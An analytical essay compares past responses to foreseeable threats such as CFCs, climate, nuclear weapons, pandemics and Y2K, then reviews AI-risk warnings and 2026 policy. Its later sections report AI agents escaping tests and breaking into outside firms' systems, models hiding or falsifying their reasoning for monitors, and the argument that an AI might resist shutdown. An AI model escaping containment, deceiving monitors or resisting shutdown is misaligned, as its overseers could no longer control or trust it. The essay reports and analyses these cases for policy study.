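How quickly governments adopt a first rule is a poor guide to whether their response will be adequate. Governments agreed on new health regulations two years after SARS and were still unprepared for COVID-19. Congress and NASA took 18 years to set a target for finding large asteroids, and then NASA found nearly all of them.

The successes have a lot in common. Few people had to change what they did, those people had an alternative, and the cost was modest. Cheating was either fairly easy to notice or pointless. Because these features usually occurred together, seven cases can't show which of them mattered most.

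The failures are more useful for testing which conditions are enough for governments to act. Efforts to control nuclear weapons failed in 1946 even though only two governments mattered, so having few actors is not enough. Pandemic preparation was cheap and threatened no major industry, but governments still neglected it, so low cost is not enough either. Rivalry does not always prevent agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

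The historian Bess puts more weight on rivalry in *Planet in Peril* (2022). He compares fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI, and writes that efforts to control them have failed because each competitor feared that another would go ahead. That claim fits the 1946 talks well but is too strong for the test ban or the rules on recombinant DNA. Bess still thinks people can overcome these dangers through decades of gradual cooperation.

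Substitutes are harder to assess, because policy helped to create them. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that technology came first, because DuPont had identified a replacement for its main refrigerant by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the company sold no such product for years, and said in 1986 that it needed regulation to create a market. Solar power likewise became cheap after governments had paid people to buy it. A government that waits for a good substitute before acting may therefore wait a long time.

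Visible harm helped prompt action in several cases. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs after the discovery of the ozone hole, and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere after fallout had reached children's teeth. They acted without such harm on recombinant DNA and large asteroids, but those measures mainly affected a few laboratories or one agency's budget. Visible harm also did not guarantee an adequate response, as Hiroshima and SARS showed.

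The measures that lasted best needed little upkeep. Astronomers don't have to find the same asteroid again every year, and a company that has closed its CFC plants has little reason to rebuild them. Masks and many arms treaties expire, so they have to be replaced or renewed.

### Sunstein's explanation: what each country expects to gain

Ozone depletion and climate change look much alike. In both, long-lived gases from many countries cause harm that no country can stop alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) argues that the Montreal and Kyoto protocols fared so differently mainly because of what the United States expected to gain from each.

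The EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to bring the United States about $170 in benefits for every dollar of cost. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein used estimates by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put American costs at $325 billion and benefits at $12 billion, or about 4 cents in benefits for every dollar of cost. The benefits were small partly because the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

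On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, and would have lost from Kyoto even if every party complied. Neither treaty therefore posed the usual collective action problem for the United States.

National interest also helps to explain why Britain resisted controls on CFCs, which a large British company exported, but supported Kyoto a decade later. By 1997 British emissions were 5% below their 1990 level, so much of the promised cut had already happened. German emissions had fallen by 10% because East German industry had collapsed. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they were already 30% below it.

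Canada is harder to explain by self-interest. It ratified the treaty even though its target was nearly as strict as that of the United States and its emissions had risen more, by 24% between 1990 and 2003 compared with 13%. Sunstein suggests that some governments regarded their targets as aspirations, which fits Canada's later withdrawal. But the theory is hard to disprove if refusing to join and joining without intending to comply both count as self-interest. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, which compares the United States and Australia with Canada and three others that ratified, also considers elections, politicians' moral commitments and political institutions.

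The cost estimates are another weakness. An early Clinton administration analysis estimated that Kyoto would add 4 to 6 cents to the price of a gallon of petrol, while an industry-funded study estimated 65 cents. Sunstein reasonably replies that only the perceived costs matter for his argument, but politicians can choose the estimate that supports what they already want. If they do, the estimates explain less than they seem to. Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. That difference is real, but it is also one reason Kyoto looked so expensive.

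Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two treaties, and his explanation, national interest, fits the other cases unevenly. It fits 1946, when each government expected to be less safe if it moved first, although nobody could estimate that loss in money. It also explains why the United States paid for an asteroid search alone, but not why Congress then set a harder target without funding it. The theory fails most clearly on pandemic preparation, which would have repaid almost any rich country many times over. It hardly applies to recombinant DNA, where scientists made the first decisions.

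### Barrett's explanation: whose effort decides the result

Scott Barrett, the economist who stressed the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, has also proposed a way of sorting global problems. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, starts from the fact that deflecting an asteroid, eradicating polio and limiting climate change need different actors with different incentives. The seven cases fit his categories roughly like this:

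| Category | What decides the result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | What one capable country does | Asteroids |
| Weakest link | What the least effective country does | Containing a new disease |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of what all countries do | Ozone, climate |
| Mutual restraint | Whether everyone holds back | Both nuclear cases, recombinant DNA |

The scheme explains the asteroid search best. One country could carry out the search alone, so no treaty was needed. A review of *Why Cooperate?* adds that countries still tend to provide too little of the goods that one country can supply alone, because each leader would rather have another country pay. That may be why other governments contributed so little to the search, but NASA's long delays came mostly from domestic budget disputes.

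A disease that one country fails to contain threatens all the others. That explains how a pandemic starts better than it explains how many people die. COVID-19 reached South Korea and the United States at almost the same time, but in 2020 it killed about 60 times as many people per head in the United States as in South Korea.

The other two categories each contain a success and a failure, so something other than category must explain the different outcomes. For ozone and climate, Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me* summarises Barrett's reasons why the Montreal Protocol worked: large health benefits, modest costs, payments to poorer countries, and trade sanctions. The first two are close to Sunstein's explanation. Among the cases of restraint, ease of verification made much of the difference, because finding a hidden bomb factory required inspectors and detecting a test in the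 air did not.

Barrett's categories help identify who has to act, and Sunstein's comparison helps predict whether they will want to. Neither explains why governments neglect cheap precautions that would benefit their own people. Healy and Malhotra's finding that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness is more useful for explaining this.

### A survey of people who prepared early

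All seven cases are famous, so even a crude wider sample is useful. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for precedents for work on the risks of AI by searching for people who had tackled a severe and complex problem decades in advance. To count as a clear example, they had to have done so without broad scientific concern, experience of similar problems, or feedback on whether their efforts were working.

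Korzekwa collected 20 leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. He scored each one from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average.

| Criterion | What earned a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before the threat was due | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a difficult forecast | 5 |
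| Novelty | Solutions to past threats were little help | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists backed the effort | 2 |
| Specificity | The solution was useful for little else | 2 |

The first two criteria account for about two-thirds of the weight, so a high score mainly means that people acted early and with little guidance, whether or not they succeeded.

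Korzekwa found no clear examples, though he thought six cases deserved a closer look. The average score was 5.6. Leo Szilard, whom he used as a benchmark, scored 7.24. Efforts against antibiotic resistance came closest, with 7.11. The Non-Proliferation Treaty scored 6.14, and the Asilomar conference, a second benchmark, scored 5.70. The American response in the late 1950s to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles scored lowest, at 3.22.

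Most cases fell short because people had more feedback than he expected. The cases averaged 3.8 on that criterion, and none scored above 7. For example, when the Swiss planned their mountain fortifications, they could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars.

One person, Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each case, so the ranking means little. His high estimates were on average 80% above his low ones, and more than half of the cases might rank above Szilard's. The survey also makes an error in its top-ranked case, Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Doctors had reported penicillin-resistant staphylococci by 1942, but the survey dates the first documented resistant bacteria to more than 20 years after the lecture. Fleming was therefore partly describing a problem that had already begun.

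A search of 10 to 20 hours suggests that examples of people preparing well for a distant threat without feedback are hard to find, even for someone offering money for them, but it can't establish that nobody has ever done so.

### How common are false alarms?

If most warnings were false, governments would be right to ignore many of them. In a study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that other writers had described as regulation of minor or non-existent risks. They accepted only four:

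- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- a 1977 decision to put warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people
- American reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation
- extra maize planting in 1971, for fear that a crop disease would return as badly as the year before

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers. One was acid rain. Some critics had called it harmless to American forests, but a federal review found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. The rest were mostly alarms that regulators never acted on, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

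Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms. Their evidence supports this in part, since only four of their 88 cases were false alarms even though the list came largely from writers who were looking for overreaction. But the 88 include unsettled cases, so four in 88 is not the rate of false alarms. Counting only the four false alarms and the roughly 30 proven dangers, the share is about one in eight.

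Their definition of a false alarm also requires a regulator to have acted, which excludes some harmful scares. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. This scare does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but many British parents refused it. In 2012 and 2013 more than 1,200 people around Swansea caught measles, many of them children who had missed the vaccine during the scare.

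Even a justified precaution can be larger than necessary. Before the 1976 campaign, one government adviser suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The advisory committee never openly discussed the idea, partly because some members thought distribution would take too long. The government later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits over the vaccine's alleged side effects.

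### Y2K and *The Population Bomb*

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so in 2000 they might have behaved as if it were 1900. Programmers had warned about this Y2K problem since the 1970s. By common estimates, the world spent $300 billion to $600 billion on it, mostly in the late 1990s, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

People still disagree about whether there would have been a disaster without the Y2K repairs. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small organisations that did little also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had fixed. Some errors did get through, including one that made a computer in Sheffield miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

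Banks, power companies and pension offices probably needed most of the Y2K repairs, while many smaller organisations could probably have waited and fixed whatever broke. AI Impacts gives Y2K a score of only 5.76, partly because the solution was easy and people could leave it until shortly before the deadline.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because of new varieties and more fertiliser. Birth rates later fell across most of the world.

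Fear of hunger motivated some of the plant breeders who helped avert the famine, but they had started work long before Ehrlich's book came out, so its warning did not prompt them. Ehrlich also wrote that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs", so he was not just predicting what would happen if nobody acted. Fear of overpopulation also did serious harm. In 1976 the Indian government sterilised millions of men, many of them under pressure or by force.

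### Do people always avert disasters they can see coming?

Scott Adams, who drew the comic strip *Dilbert*, proposed a "Law of Slow-Moving Disasters", quoted in *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything”*, that "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed". His examples were nuclear war, mass hunger from population growth, running out of oil and the American government's debt.

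These examples are weaker than they look. Luck may be a large part of why there has been no nuclear war. Adams took comfort from a shrinking deficit, but the debt was still growing, though more slowly, and it has more than doubled since.

There are also counterexamples. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year. Newspapers described the weak levees in New Orleans for years. In 2001, the federal emergency agency listed a major hurricane there among the country's three most likely catastrophes (Harford, 2020, *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*). Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. Among the seven cases, climate change is the clearest exception.

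If every continuing disaster counts as one that people haven't fixed yet, no evidence could contradict Adams's law. This is a problem for defending the law on the grounds that smoking is declining in rich countries and that the world may yet deal with climate change.

A Wilson Center report claims nearly the opposite, that slow problems "seldom galvanize people to action" because human brains did not evolve to notice them. That is also too general. The slow build-up of CFCs gave governments time to strengthen a weak treaty, although they became alarmed only after the ozone hole was discovered.

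In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert made the more careful claim that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. He called this error sleepwalk bias. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Another is that people confuse a forecast of what will happen with a warning of what will happen if nobody acts. Schubert accepts that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but he thinks they do so less often than pessimists expect.

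*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes separating the two kinds of prediction. Suppose a disaster is 60% likely if nobody acts and 5% likely if people do, and there is a 70% chance that they will:

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%

Someone who warns of a 60% risk and someone who forecasts 21.5% may agree, if the warning assumes that nobody acts and the forecast allows for the action people are likely to take. A forecast can also change how people behave and still be accurate. If announcing a probability *p* frightens people enough to make the true probability 0.6 − 0.5*p*, a forecast of 40% will match the true probability.

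The seven cases contain both kinds of error, expecting too little of the response to a threat and expecting too much. Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons looks like the first kind, sleepwalk bias, if we read it as a forecast. The experts who ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness expected too much of its government. To find out which error is more common, researchers would need a representative sample of old predictions, with a record of what each forecaster assumed about the response. Schubert offered a handful of examples, so his claim about sleepwalk bias is plausible but untested.

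### Why counting cases misleads

When people act on a warning and the disaster does not happen, the warning can look wrong. A list of failed predictions will therefore include some of the most useful warnings. Y2K is hard to classify for this reason, and ozone depletion might be too if scientists had not measured the hole and modelled what more CFCs would have done.

The count also overrepresents famous cases. The forgotten ones include both successes and false alarms, so nobody can tell whether a complete list would make people look better or worse at handling warnings.

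The most serious gap is extinction, because nobody survives to record it. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a disaster with a 50% chance of killing everyone. About 500 would survive, and historians on every one of them could write that their species had never failed to avert extinction, but they could not infer from that record the odds they had faced.

Smaller disasters leave survivors who can count them and learn from near misses. Natural dangers also leave older evidence. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's roughly 200,000 years of survival to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They also tested whether the lack of observers after an extinction could overturn this result and found that it probably did not. But their estimate applies only to dangers that people have faced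 all along, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and not to weapons and technologies less than a century old.

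## How people have responded to warnings about AI so far

Humanity has no record of surviving the threat from AI, and is still responding to it. For about seventy years a few scientists warned that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and hardly anyone acted. Since 2023 governments and companies have done a good deal, but most of it consists of promises they can drop without penalty.

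### The warnings, from Turing to the companies' own staff

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, warned about thinking machines in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. If machines could think, he said, they might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years, which gave his listeners little reason to act quickly.

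In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people might give a machine a goal that was not quite what they wanted, and that it might act too fast for them to stop it. One of his examples was a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which had learned to beat Samuel. Samuel replied in the same journal that machines have no will of their own. But Wiener's warning did not depend on machines having a will, because a machine could do damage just by following badly chosen instructions.

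I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did all intellectual work better than people could design a better machine, and that machine could design a still better one. Good thought someone would probably build the first such machine before 2000. He was wrong about the date, and missed forecasts like his probably made later warnings easier to dismiss.

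In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would pursue it better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It might therefore resist its makers even if they had given it no hostile purpose. The first practical response was to fund research, such as the $10 million Elon Musk gave for work on AI safety in 2015.

The warnings reached a much wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory stopped. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They kept building AI systems after endorsing the warning, whereas DuPont had spent a decade disputing the evidence against CFCs.

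In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

In July 2026, 1,386 people who worked at leading AI companies signed a milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

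### Public opinion

Americans have become more worried about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%.

Most Americans also favour caution in polls about AI policy. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition, commissioned a poll in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute's poll deserves some suspicion because it campaigns on the issue, but Gallup also found majority support for caution.

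These surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they may understate current concern. They also don't show how much people care about AI compared with prices or health care. Americans have also told researchers that they favour disaster preparedness, but they haven't rewarded it at elections.

### Which measures are binding

| Date | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US order that developers report on their largest models | Binding until January 2025 |
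| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Pledge |
| May 2024 | Safety commitments by 16 companies in Seoul | Pledge |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act comes into force | Binding, with powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| January 2026 | California's law on advanced AI takes effect | Binding |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Pledge |

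At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China signed the same declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the second, in Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Then the emphasis moved away from safety. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its final statement. The New Delhi meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit.

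The European Union has the strongest AI law, which requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first use of these powers in October. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms. The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations this month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The law is the strongest on AI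 in the world, but some lawyers think its research exemption covers such tests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

US states have gone further than the federal government. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027. Congress has argued repeatedly over whether to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state regulation, but the White House and its allies in Congress tried again in 2026.

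The main federal response to the escaped agents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

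Britain wants an international agreement before it writes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes that the G20 group of large economies will adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the group. He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts to check developers' work, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan depends on American and Chinese support. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

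Lawmaking has moved more slowly than the technology. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that four years earlier AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

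### What the companies offered in November 2026

Amodei called for slower frontier AI development in September 2026, and other major developers backed him, according to *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White). On 30 November he said how Anthropic would act on that call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside every leading company. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including ones a company uses only internally.

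Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). It moved more than 100 technical employees to such work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using that model to help build more capable ones.

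OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

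Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves out the hardest parts, including where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also disputed the proposed measure, perplexity, responding on 4 December that it misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Still, an agreed limit could be useful even if somewhat arbitrary. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups usually cooperated when they knew where the danger began and never did when they had to guess.

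OpenAI says it had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September because an agent had escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay.

Embedded evaluators are the companies' most concrete step towards verification. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced arrangements with METR and three other groups, though it can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Outsiders can now see far more than they could from published test results. But both companies' arrangements are voluntary, and evaluators who find a serious problem cannot make a company stop.

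### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has estimated how long Anthropic's steps would delay dangerous AI (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Dewi Gould and J Bostock separately used the group's model to calculate how long a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence, or ASI (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

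| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
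| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A six-week delay in training sets Anthropic back only a few days, because its researchers keep working and can use what they learn when training starts in January. A waiting period for every new model delays progress more because the lost time adds up. Research can still continue with the company's previous model, which is only slightly worse.

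Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's figures imply that each extra day of waiting postpones superintelligence by about two days:

(126 − 37) / (60 − 14) ≈ 1.9

If that ratio held for longer waits, companies would need to wait about six months after every new model to gain one year, but Anthropic has promised to wait two weeks.

These numbers are very uncertain. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model, so they are not independent, and nobody can yet test that model. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. Still, it would be surprising if postponing one training run while research continued delayed dangerous AI by anything close to six weeks. The estimates measure only time, and moving 100 people to safety work could matter more than the delay if it leads to better safeguards.

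Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is considering how the delay affects Anthropic's competitive position, while Lifland is considering how much it helps everyone else. Both can be right because, as is usual in a collective action problem, one company can give up a good part of its lead and barely reduce the danger.

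They disagree more deeply about whether to stop. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland's group would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. The group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Amodei more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85.

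### Competition, a lawsuit and doubts inside the companies

Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its public share sale, which also set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

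Competition law may also make it harder for companies to slow down together. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a safety agreement can look like a cartel. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against the coordination that both men want. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem.

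Some of the strongest doubts about AI safety come from inside AI companies. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profits first.

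The sources are anonymous, and nobody knows what share of employees agrees with them. But neither company denied the account. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to them.

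### The five questions

1. **When was the first credible warning?** Turing raised the danger in public in 1951, but Wiener's article of 1960 was the first prominent one to explain in any detail how the harm could happen.
2. **When was the first binding action?** President Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models in October 2023, 63 years after Wiener's article. The EU's law goes much further, because the Commission can restrict a model as well as ask about it.
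3. **Was harm visible by then?** The catastrophe that people fear had not happened in 2023 and has not happened since, so the action against it is still preventive. The break-ins of 2026 were warning shots, and several of the latest measures are reactions to them.
4. **Was the action enough?** Nobody can say yet. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).
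5. **Did it last?** Biden's order lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. The EU's enforcement powers are four months old and the White House accord is two months old, so neither has had time to show whether it will last.

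## What the record implies for the claim about AI

Written out as premises, the claim that humans would see a threat from AI coming and respond looks like this:

1. Humans can foresee a threat and coordinate against it.
2. They have done so against past threats.
3. AI is like those threats in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore humans will foresee the threat from AI and coordinate against it in time.

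The conclusion that people *will* respond requires the premise that they reliably responded in the past. If they only sometimes responded, it follows only that they might do so again. It is easy to defend the weaker premise by citing the Montreal Protocol and then draw the stronger conclusion.

### Testing the premises

Humans can foresee threats. Credible people described all seven dangers before most of the harm came, and several of their forecasts were excellent. But they were usually better at predicting that a danger existed than what form it would take. Nobody expected the ozone hole to open over Antarctica, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb underestimated its yield by a factor of two and a half, and Britain prepared for an influenza pandemic but faced a coronavirus. People can also coordinate, as they did when every country joined the ozone treaty.

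The premise about past responses is false if it means that people reliably act in time. They did not for climate change, the nuclear arms race or pandemics. Only two of the seven responses, the rules on recombinant DNA and the search for the largest asteroids, were adequate for the main danger and came before visible harm. Neither required a big industry or an army to give up something it valued. Governments strengthened the ozone treaty after the damage had appeared, which was good enough because the ozone layer can recover.

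A late response might be good enough for AI too, if the first serious disaster were small enough to survive and frightening enough to make people stop. But relying on this changes the claim from people seeing a disaster coming to people learning from one.

AI resembles different past threats in different ways. Like recombinant DNA, it comes from a small number of laboratories, and some of the people who work in them raised the alarm. Like nuclear weapons, it makes rival governments afraid of falling behind, and like fossil fuels, it promises large profits. The comparison with recombinant DNA is the most encouraging, but the biologists had much less to lose by stopping than AI developers do.

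### COVID-19 as a rehearsal

In 2020 AI safety researchers argued about how much they could learn about AI from the coronavirus pandemic. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind drew a gloomy lesson in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In a slow takeoff, AI rises from roughly human ability to far greater ability over years rather than days or weeks. Krakovna used a definition by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

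Krakovna used COVID-19 to challenge the view, held by many people, that a slow takeoff would be safer because institutions could learn from weaker AI systems, notice warning signs and agree on the problem in time. She argued that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and most institutions had wasted them. They had learned from SARS, but those lessons did not carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare for testing. In March 2020, many people were still calling the disease "just like the flu". Dismissing the danger seemed more prudent than calling for early action, which looked like panic. She expected the same with AI, where people can keep deciding that the latest advance is not real AI.

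Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised her argument in the Alignment Newsletter and disagreed with part of it. He pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be ample for a danger that built up over years. However, those two months came after the outbreak had begun. Britain had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19 and did not finish acting on most of the lessons. Shah himself thought AI might never produce a single crisis that forced quick decisions.

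Shah's better argument was that people can prevent the danger from AI at its source by declining to deploy a dangerous system, whereas they cannot stop viruses from evolving. Krakovna answered that governments could also make pandemics less likely, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah agreed, but said they could not eliminate pandemics with current technology. He is right that the two cases differ, and people did succeed with CFCs and recombinant DNA by restricting something they were making, but they have failed to control carbon dioxide, which they also produce.

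Shah also argued that COVID-19 had brought many new problems, while the causes of dangerous behaviour in AI would already be familiar from weaker systems. Others objected that governments had failed at old problems too, and he conceded that novelty did not explain those failures. He thought institutions worked well enough to keep the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if nobody could make it safe.

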